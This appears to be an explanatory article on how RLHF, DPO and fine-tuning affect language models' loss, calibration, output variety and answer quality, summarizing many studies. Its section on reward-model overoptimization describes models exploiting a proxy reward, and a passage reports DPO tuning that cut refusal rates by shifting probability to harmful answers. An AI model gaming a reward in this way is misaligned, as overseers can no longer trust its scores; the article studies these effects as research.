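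The tuned model also exaggerates people's preferences. A reward difference of 1 means that 73% of people would choose the preferred answer, but with b at 0.5 the model gives that answer a probability of 88%. In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the model never gives the minority's preferred answer. Without a penalty, this happens even when the majority is only 51%. Xiao and colleagues, who coined the term, propose a different penalty whose optimum matches the preferences in the reward model. In their experiments with Llama 2 7B, it reduced the KL divergence between the tuned model and those preferences from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still a large mismatch.

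### Measurements on real text

The derivation applies only to answers to the training prompts, and only if the model reaches the optimum. During RLHF, the reward model does not score Wikipedia articles, and the penalty does not apply to them. The loss on Wikipedia can still change, because the same parameters that produce the answers also predict all other text. The size and direction of that change have to be measured.

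*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that tuned models had higher loss than their base models on all nine text collections tested. The collections included Wikipedia, web pages, research papers, news stories published after the models' release, example instructions and chat data. The study compared Llama 2 with two tuned versions, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and the open model OLMo with one.

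The rise in loss on chat data is more surprising, since tuning is meant to produce good chat answers. But under the formula, tuning lowers the loss on a text only if the text's reward exceeds b × ln Z. Among the huge number of possible long answers, the ones in an existing chat dataset probably seldom score that well. A tuned model can concentrate probability on its own way of answering a question and so assign low probability to a good answer written by someone else.

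*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) gives figures for a collection of about 80 million words, including web pages, books, code and academic papers.

| Model | Perplexity per word | Change in loss from the 7B base model (nats per word) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.856 | – |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 13.911 | +0.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.773 | −0.12 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.803 | – |
| OLMo 2 7B, after DPO | 12.762 | +0.26 |
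| OLMo 2 13B | 8.756 | −0.11 |

Tuning raised the loss two to three times as much as nearly doubling the model's size lowered it. Someone who saw only these losses would wrongly conclude that Llama 2 7B Chat was much weaker than its base version. Tjuatja and Neubig also searched for groups of words that one model predicted better than another, and found some in dialogue and conversation where the tuned models did better. The average loss therefore rose despite a few gains of the kind the formula allows.

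Both comparisons are between the base model and the final model, so the rise in loss includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning as well as that of RLHF or DPO.

Further training does not easily undo the damage. Li and colleagues trained the base and tuned models further on each of the target collections, and the tuned models generally still had higher loss. This does not establish a permanent loss of ability, because the base models received the same extra training and started with lower loss. Longer training might still close the gap.

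Tuning can also worsen a model's ranking of the possible next words, not just the probabilities it assigns them. Li and colleagues measured this with a version of Shannon's guessing game, counting how many wrong words each model ranked above the correct last word of a story passage. After tuning, the average rose from 7.62 to 9.99 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 6.18 to 8.64 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's first guess was still right almost as often (66.5% of the time, down from 67.6%), so tuning mostly changed its ranking of less likely words, which also affects average loss.

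Work on newer models has mostly measured related quantities instead of loss on documents. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) tested how well models match a target distribution, where many answers are valid and each should appear with a certain frequency. Instruction-tuned models did worse than their base versions on every task. The paper's own post-training method, which trains models to match such distributions, did better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. Whether further training damages a model's probabilities therefore depends on what the training optimizes.

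Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether six open base models and their tuned versions could judge if a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and tuning made those answers less accurate on average. On another task, judging whether negated statements were true, tuning corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. In both cases, tuning mainly changed how the models' answers used information already in their internal states. Laubrock did not measure next-token loss, but the result makes it plausible that a tuned model keeps some knowledge of text that its probabilities no longer reflect.

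### Why loss on the model's own text falls

Tuned models become very good at predicting their own text, even as their loss on other people's text rises. A model's average loss on text sampled from its own probabilities is the entropy of those probabilities. In the worked example, tuning makes the model give one answer most of the time, which raises its loss on the 50/50 text but lowers this entropy from 0.693 to 0.365 nats.

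The formula does not guarantee that entropy falls. If the reference model gives 90% to a bad answer and 10% to a good one, the same rewards and penalty move them to 55% and 45%, and the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.688 nats. In practice, a prompt usually has many possible answers and the reward favours a small share of them, so entropy falls.

Li and colleagues found that tuned models gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on text they had generated themselves. For base models the figure was well below 0.7, both on their own text and on text written by people. On text written by people, however, the tuned models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did, so tuning did not make them more confident on all text.

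*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the same narrowing in newer models. The paper's branching factor is e raised to the average entropy per token of a model's own output, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, tuning reduced it by a factor of two to five, so loss on the model's own text fell by 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. At the start of an answer, the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. OLMo 2 and Qwen models showed similar patterns.

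Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually shrinks as an answer gets longer, in base models as well as tuned ones. But Cao and colleagues found that the entropy of base models kept rising as they wrote. The difference probably comes from the sampling method. Yang's group sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, which removes most of the unlikely choices that would make a base model's later text less predictable.

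Supervised fine-tuning may cause much of the narrowing. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that a 1.4-billion-parameter model's perplexity on its own answers fell from 7.10 to 6.32 after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 6.25 with RLHF or 6.15 with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounted for about four fifths of the total fall in loss, or more. These results come from one small model and one set of prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, so the split could be very different for other models or prompts.

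The narrowing also shows up in the wording. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and adjusted the sampling so that base and tuned models used about equally varied phrases overall. For the tuned models, the most common string of ten tokens appeared in 60% of the answers to a prompt on average, almost twice the share for base models. About a quarter of the answers shared a string of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. In nearly all the answers to a question about Python and JavaScript, several long passages appeared word for word in the same order, with varied wording between them, a pattern the base models did not show.

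Li and colleagues think the repeated passages work as a plan. A model that has to write hundreds of tokens towards a goal must predict roughly what it will write later, which it can do only by ruling out most continuations. But to predict other people's text well, it has to give those continuations some probability. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that a model of fixed size can never be equally good at both tasks. The repeated passages could have a simpler explanation, though. Some stock phrases earn high rewards, and the formula raises the probability of whatever earns a high reward.

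There is better evidence that the tuned model keeps to a subset of what the base model might write. Li and colleagues found that a base model's internal states were more useful for predicting the tuned model's upcoming tokens than the other way round. Yang and colleagues found that starting a base model's answer with a few words in the style of a tuned model, such as "Sure", also quickly lowers the base model's branching factor. So the base model could already produce predictable answers, and tuning makes it more likely to start one.

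### Lost calibration

Tuning also weakens the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of two-option questions, and option A is right on 70% of them. A calibrated reference model gives A a probability of 70%. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With b at 0.5, the formula raises the probability of A to 84%. A is still right only 70% of the time, so the average loss on these questions rises from 0.611 to 0.670 nats, even though the model has lost no knowledge.

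OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's confidence in the options of multiple-choice questions against how often those options were right, before and after post-training. The base model was highly calibrated, and the tuned model was clearly less so. The two versions scored about equally on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the drop in calibration did not come from a general loss of knowledge.

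OpenAI's comparison covers all of post-training at once. Nakkiran and colleagues separated the stages by testing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. Their theory predicts this, because next-token loss rewards calibrated probabilities, unlike the DPO objective.

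*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, along with RLHF, as a cause of worse calibration, and adds that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. But *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model already trained with reinforcement learning had an average calibration error of only 0.034 after further supervised fine-tuning, meaning that its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. The fine-tuning data included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, which ordinary fine-tuning data usually lacks. Supervised fine-tuning can apparently help or harm calibration, depending on the training examples.

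The choice of reward also affects calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small Qwen and Gemma models with several rewards. A reward for correct answers alone produced the most overconfidence. Rewards based on the Brier score, which is also strictly proper, produced good calibration in the Qwen 2.5 model that the paper examines most closely, and the other models showed similar trends.

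Temperature scaling is a common way to correct a model's confidence after training. It divides the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, by a number T chosen on separate test questions. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that the best T for Gemma 3 12B on two-option geography questions was 3.3, which turns a confidence of 99% into 80%. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), temperature scaling reduced a Llama 3 model's calibration error from 0.281 to 0.100 on the MMLU exam, but left it at 0.245, down from 0.462, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

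A single temperature cannot correct every prediction. In the example above, a T of 1.94 brings the model's confidence back from 84% to 70%, but questions on which the reference model was 90% confident need a T of 1.73. More importantly, temperature scaling leaves the order of the options unchanged. It could not have repaired the rankings in the guessing game, so it can reverse only part of the increase in loss on general text.

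*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) rescaled the confidence that a model stated in words after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. On medical questions, the best T was about 47.9, which compressed stated confidences of 50% to 100% into a range of 50% to 62%. Rescaling made the average confidence more realistic, but it did not improve the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

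Asking a model how confident it is can sometimes give a better estimate of its uncertainty than reading its token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. A tuned model may therefore have usable information about its own uncertainty that next-token loss does not measure.

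### How DPO can lower the probability of preferred answers

DPO starts from the same optimum as RLHF. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = b × ln(tuned(y)/ref(y)) + b × ln Z. When one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, the Z terms cancel, so developers can put the difference straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and train without a reward model. As Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, set out, the loss for one pair is

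−ln σ(b × [ln(tuned(preferred)/ref(preferred)) − ln(tuned(rejected)/ref(rejected))])

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). This loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. Suppose both start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. With b at 0.1, the DPO loss improves from 0.693 to 0.585. The next-token loss on the preferred answer gets worse by 0.693 nats, and the 14.5% of probability that the two answers lost goes to answers that nobody compared.

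Yuan and colleagues trace this to overlap between the two answers. Each answer has a gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises its log-probability fastest. One small DPO step changes the log-probability of the preferred answer in proportion to

(squared length of its gradient) − (overlap between the two gradients)

where the overlap is the inner product, and it changes that of the rejected answer in proportion to the overlap minus the squared length of the rejected gradient. If the squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the overlap is 5, the preferred answer changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4. The margin grows by 3, as intended, while both answers become less likely. Answers that share many tokens tend to have a large overlap. In one experiment with summaries, both kinds of answer became more likely in a Mistral model and less likely in a Llama 3 model. *DPO-Shift* (2025)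 also found large falls for both kinds on test data, so the effect is not limited to the pairs in the training set.

Some of these falls in probability are harmless or even desirable. A preferred answer is only better than the one it was compared with, and if both are mediocre, both have a lower probability at the optimum. Whether a fall is harmful depends on which answers gain the lost probability.

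Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tested preference tuning on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely. When they trained it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely. Training a smaller model, OLMo 1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. Training against "Never" apparently also trains against the meaning it shares with "No", which is most of the meaning of both words.

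They then used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Many of the preference pairs consisted of two refusals, one better than the other. The refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations largely prevented the drop, and worked better than the more common remedy of adding next-token loss on the preferred answers to the DPO objective.

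## Why answers can improve while loss gets worse

Next-token loss and answer quality are averages over different texts. For a given prompt,

loss = average of −ln q(y) over answers y that people wrote

quality = average rating of y over answers y that the model writes

where q(y) is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. A low loss requires the model to give some probability to every answer a person might write. High quality requires only that the answers it produces are good.

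### Covering human text and writing good text

Suppose a model answers exactly as a good human writer would 90% of the time and writes garbage the other 10%. It gives every human answer at least 0.9 times the probability that a perfect model of the writer would, so its loss on a whole answer is at most −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, higher than the perfect model's. For a 100-token answer, that is only about 0.001 nats per token, yet on average one reply in ten would be useless.

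The argument comes from *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015), which describes an image generator that produces noise 99% of the time and samples from a good model the other 1%. Its loss is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, per image worse than the good model's, a small gap given that different models' losses on small images can differ by thousands of nats. The noisy model would also classify images well, because real images are so much more probable under the good model than under the noise that the noise hardly affects the result. Something similar may help explain how a base model can write badly but do well on multiple-choice tests, where it only has to judge text that other people wrote.

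In the opposite case, a lookup table of training images produces convincing pictures but has a very high loss on new images. For a language model, suppose a question has 1,000 equally good answers, and people give each of them equally often. A model that gives one answer 99.9% of the time and divides the rest evenly among the others has a loss of 13.8 nats, twice the minimum of 6.9, but someone who rated its answers one at a time would find nothing wrong with them.

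*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) makes the same point about text. Human raters can judge quality, but they miss a lack of variety and would not catch a model that copies its training data. Perplexity does capture variety, but it penalizes occasional bad output too lightly.

Theis and colleagues' mixture also shows, though, that good answers don't strictly require a high loss. A model that writes excellent answers 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model has a loss at most 4.61 nats per answer above the base model's. Llama 2 7B Chat's loss on general text was 0.34 nats per word above its base model's, or 34 nats over 100 words. Better answers therefore don't logically require most of that increase.

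### The most probable text is often dull

If a model's probabilities measured quality, its most probable answer would be its best. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* with GPT-2 Large, OpenAI's 762-million-parameter model. They gave it the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several candidate texts at once to get closer to the most probable text overall. Pure sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, and nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 95%.

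| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Loss (nats per token) | Passages ending in a repetitive loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 2.52 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.39 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 3.12 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 2.57 | 0.36% |

Text from beam search was far more predictable than human writing and often repeated the same phrase over and over, because each repetition made the next more probable. Pure sampling, by contrast, drew too many unlikely tokens and became incoherent.

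Nucleus sampling improved the text without further training, but it made the loss infinite. It assigns zero probability to every token outside the chosen set, and human writers eventually use one of those tokens. Holtzman and colleagues had to mix some of the original probabilities back in to give nucleus sampling a usable score on a measure that combines human ratings with probabilities.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a biased coin to explain why the most probable text is untypical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but its probability is only 0.003%. Each sequence with exactly ten tails is billions of times less probable, but there are so many of them that the chance of getting one is 13%. Human writing resembles these typical sequences in that it regularly includes mildly surprising words.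 Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, and text that is predictable at every word gives the reader very little information.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 sentences to which a GPT-2 model gave widely varying probabilities. Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58, or 1.9 nats per token for a 30-token continuation, and then fell, a pattern they called the likelihood trap. Very improbable sentences were nonsense and very probable ones were repetitive. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's ordinary samples were more probable than the turning point, so the trap mainly affects methods that search for high-probability text.

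These experiments used models that are now old and small, and modern models loop less, but probability is still an unreliable guide to which answer is best. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested eight decoding methods on Qwen and Olmo models, using mathematics, science, medicine, programming and instruction-following tests. Among answers to different questions in the same test, the more probable ones were often more likely to be correct. But among several answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness was on average about zero, except on the MATH500 mathematics problems, where it was positive. Changing the decoding settings to produce more probable answers did not reliably improve accuracy.

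Text can also improve while loss stays the same. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained models to give less probability to repeated and overused words. The models produced less dull and repetitive text, and their perplexity did not get worse.

### Training past the lowest validation loss

Developers usually stop training a model when its loss on held-out examples starts to rise. OpenAI kept training past that point when it built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts, going through them 16 times. Loss on held-out answers was lowest after the first pass. Further passes increased the loss but improved both the reward model's scores and human preference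 ratings, so OpenAI chose the final version by reward score.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Meta also found that answers improved while loss got worse. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference tuning. As training went on, perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out answers from the question site Stack Exchange, while ChatGPT gave the model's answers higher scores for helpfulness. They therefore chose a checkpoint by hand, using 50 test prompts, instead of by perplexity. People judged the finished model's answers to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons.

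Both perplexity and quality rose with the number of training steps, so these results don't show that higher perplexity makes answers better, but they do show that the lowest held-out loss can be a poor place to stop. Neither study tested why they rose together, but overconfidence is a likely reason. Suppose a model has to choose between two continuations of an answer. Early in training, it picks the better one 60% of the time, with 60% confidence, and its loss is 0.67 nats. Later, it picks the better one 65% of the time, but with 95% confidence, and its loss is 1.08 nats. A user who sees only the model's top choice now gets the better answer more often, even though the loss is much higher.

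The next stage, RLHF, made a larger difference to users. OpenAI's labelers preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On customers' prompts, RLHF helped more than making the model 100 times larger. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

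### The alignment tax

Preference tuning can also make a model worse at tasks that the human raters never tested, an effect known as the alignment tax. RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public benchmarks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that mixing next-token training on pretraining text into RLHF reduced the damage on every benchmark and hardly changed labelers' preferences, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on the two reading tests. This fits the distinction between covering and writing, because the penalty applies only to answers the model produces, while next-token training applies to text that people wrote.

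The tax can depend on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic compared models before and after RLHF on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and word prediction. Small models got worse after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and scored about the same when it contained a few. Since the gain disappeared with examples in the prompt, RLHF probably helped the larger models understand what a question called for, and added little knowledge.

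These results show that a rise in loss on general text doesn't necessarily mean a general loss of ability. But Bai and colleagues' conclusion that tuning does essentially no harm to large models is too broad, because most of these tests have a single right answer and InstructGPT's remaining drops in performance were on other tasks.

### Reward is not quality either

Loss is a poor measure of a tuned model's answers, but the reward model's score is also flawed. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, and training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called its score the "gold" reward, and used its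 choices between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold reward.

The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed these curves:

best of n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

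reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and larger proxies gave better results. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward is 0.83 when choosing from 10 answers, reaches its maximum of 1.00 at 147, and falls to 0.66 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues proposed their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

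Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. If the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance, and both follow a bell curve, half of any gain in the proxy's score will be noise, but the gold reward will still rise. The gold reward falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about the unusual answers that heavy optimization produces. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, a KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, much as ending training early would have, but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from that point.

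The gold reward is itself a model's output, so these curves may not match how people would rate the answers. An experiment by Bai and colleagues partly addresses this problem because it used real human comparisons. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against one of the two. The two reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training scored the answers higher than the other did.

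More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. The rule also limits how far a model should move from its starting point for a given amount of data. Beyond that limit, loss on human text and answer quality can get worse together.

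### What ratings of single answers miss

People usually rate one answer at a time, so they can't see when a model gives nearly the same answer to everyone. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that says "I don't know", which is reasonable once but makes for a poor conversation if the chatbot says it on every turn.

Suppose there are 20 equally good ideas for a story, and people choose among them evenly. A model that does the same will produce about 8 different ideas in ten requests. A tuned model that gives its favourite 60% of the time, and divides the rest evenly, will produce fewer than 5. Readers would rate every idea the same, so average quality doesn't change. The tuned model's loss on people's ideas is 0.70 nats higher, so in this case the loss reflects a real fault, the reduced variety, that the ratings don't measure.

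For this reason, Cao and colleagues measure variety by loss on human text. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming problems. Tuning lowered the entropy of the models' writing and raised their loss on human text. A moderate drop in entropy offsets the errors that build up when base models write long texts, but the entropy of the largest tuned models had fallen too far. Lowering a base model's sampling temperature also reduced entropy and raised loss on human text.

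The narrowing that Yang and colleagues measured in newer models in 2025 supports the same conclusion. Reduced variety should do the most harm in creative work, where people want ideas that differ from one another, and in generating training data for other models. It also matters when a user combines several answers to a hard problem, since near-copies add little. But these results are only indirect evidence of lost creativity, because entropy and loss measure variety, and a varied set of stories can still be unoriginal.

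Cao and colleagues also prove that the trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their method adjusts the probability of each token according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be if the model chose it. This makes entropy match loss without increasing the loss, provided that another model can predict that future uncertainty accurately. The method would need a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes far too much computation to be practical.

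### When loss on good answers tracks quality

The case against loss is weaker when the test text consists only of good answers to one task. If those answers are similar, a model that gives them high probability will usually write good answers too. Loss could then be a way to estimate quality during supervised fine-tuning that takes little compute.

In *Training loss predicts evaluation performance, even for non-verifiable tasks*, O'Neill and Kirkby (2025) found that models with lower training loss wrote clinical notes that passed evaluation more often. They worked at Baseten, a company that adapts open models for businesses, and fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on three amounts of training data. A language model judged the notes using five prompts, which the researchers had adjusted to match the views of medical staff. Final training loss explained 74% of the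 variation in pass rates across the 15 runs, and 90% to 98% among runs with the same amount of data. A loss lower by 0.1 nats went with a pass rate about 18.5 points higher.

The fit is impressive, but the runs with the same amount of data differed only in model size. Larger models had lower loss and wrote better notes, so the researchers may have been able to predict the quality of the notes almost as well from size alone. One run separates loss from size. The 14-billion-parameter model ended with a higher loss when trained on the most data (0.265) than on about half as much (0.238). Based on the overall trend, its pass rate should have fallen by about 5 points, but it fell by 0.7. O'Neill and Kirkby say the pattern also holds for other customers' tasks and much larger models, but they give no figures.

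Baseten also measured loss on the training examples, while OpenAI and Meta measured it on held-out ones. When a model trains on the same examples many times, its training loss normally keeps falling even after its held-out loss starts to rise. Training loss could therefore have tracked quality in the InstructGPT and LIMA experiments too. The Baseten result doesn't contradict those experiments or show that held-out loss is a reliable guide to quality.

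Even when the training answers are good, minimizing the usual loss may not be the best way to fine-tune a strong model. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues compared ways of fine-tuning eight base models on 27 benchmarks. Weak models did best with the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Strong models did better with alternatives such as −p, which puts much less weight on tokens the model rated unlikely. If a token has a probability of 1%, training with −p pushes its score up only a hundredth as strongly as training with −ln p. A strong model has already learned most of what it needs for the task, so many of the tokens it rates unlikely may be errors or the writer's quirks, and the usual loss penalizes the model most heavily for failing to predict them.

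## Whether base-model loss predicts the model after tuning

A tuned model's own loss is a poor guide to its quality, but its base model's loss can still be useful. If the base models being compared differ widely in size or amount of training, the one with the lower loss is usually better after tuning. This often doesn't hold when they are the same size and differ only in their training recipe.

### Comparing models across scale

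The clearest evidence for loss as a predictor comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. They then fine-tuned models of four sizes on example lines of play and trained them further on chess puzzles, where a model received a reward of 1 if it found every correct move and 0 otherwise. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model of RLHF with an automatic check. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming.

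Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles at the end. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 after little reinforcement learning and −0.99 after a lot. Loss was a weaker predictor of scores before reinforcement learning began. Shen and colleagues sum up the pattern in a formula:

score = f(base loss) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

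C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The curve f falls as loss rises, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. For example, if f were 40% and g were 8 points, a model would score 40% at C₀ and 32% at a tenth of C₀. The gain g grew mainly with the number of pretraining tokens.

The researchers found the same pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. This is weaker evidence because all the checkpoints come from one training run. Any measure that improves steadily during training would have predicted the final scores about as well as loss did. The chess models also shared their data and design, the conditions under which loss already works best before tuning.

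### Choosing between models of the same size

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, continued the pretraining of one 1-billion-parameter model in 50 different ways, varying the data mixture, the filtering and the training objective. They fine-tuned all 50 variants on three kinds of task and checked, for each of the 1,225 pairs, whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning predicted which model would do better afterward. The table shows how often each measurement's prediction was wrong, averaged over repeated test splits. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

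| Predictor | Common sense | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower perplexity | 69.4% | 63.4% | 66.9% |
| Score on document questions, with a few examples in the prompt | 31.3% | 27.6% | 31.7% |
| Learned combination of five measurements | 24.7% | 27.3% | 24.7% |

Perplexity was much worse than guessing at predicting which model would perform better after fine-tuning. On common-sense tasks, always choosing the model with the higher perplexity would have been right 69.4% of the time, slightly more often than using the best single alternative measure. Errors this consistent must come from something that raises both perplexity and fine-tuned performance, or lowers both.

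The training objective is the most likely cause. Some variants learned to predict the next token, others to fill in missing stretches of text, and several did both. Practice at filling gaps probably does little for next-token perplexity but can help with fine-tuning. Consistent with this, perplexity on the gap-filling task correctly predicted the better model in 61% to 70% of pairs. The result is strong evidence against using next-token loss to compare models with different objectives, but weaker evidence against using it to compare two ordinary next-token models. Even the learned combination was wrong about a quarter of the time, mostly on pairs that performed similarly after fine-tuning.

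Fine-tuning can also hide real differences between base models. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 27 tiny models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The models' perplexities ranged from 89 to 384, but their GLUE scores all fell between 50.0 and 53.1. Five models with random parameters and no pretraining scored 50.9 to 52.6. Pretraining did not clearly improve these scores, so they can't show which pretraining was better.

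### Base models that respond badly to further training

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* makes a cleaner comparison because its models differ only in weight decay, the setting that keeps parameters small and is usually 0.1. The researchers trained OLMo-2-1B models on 210 billion tokens with different weight decay values, then fine-tuned each one on six sets of worked reasoning problems.

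| Weight decay | Base loss (nats per token) | Base accuracy on five benchmarks | Rank after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% | 2 |

The gap between the first two losses is small enough to ignore, but the third model's loss was almost 0.10 nats higher than the first's, and it still performed better after fine-tuning. It had also been worse on benchmarks before fine-tuning, so no one would have chosen it based on loss or benchmark scores. The paper attributes the reversal to plasticity, meaning how readily a model learns from further training. A simple classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from the internal features of models trained with more weight decay, and such features may give fine-tuning a better starting point. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation rests on correlations.

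The reversal has limits. Only four models had this much training, and across the study, lower loss still tended to go with better results. For a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the same weight decay gave both the lowest loss and the best fine-tuned model. The researchers suggest that in very large or very long training runs, a much lower loss may outweigh the benefit of plasticity.

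Longer pretraining can cause a similar reversal. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of the open model OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% worse on school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

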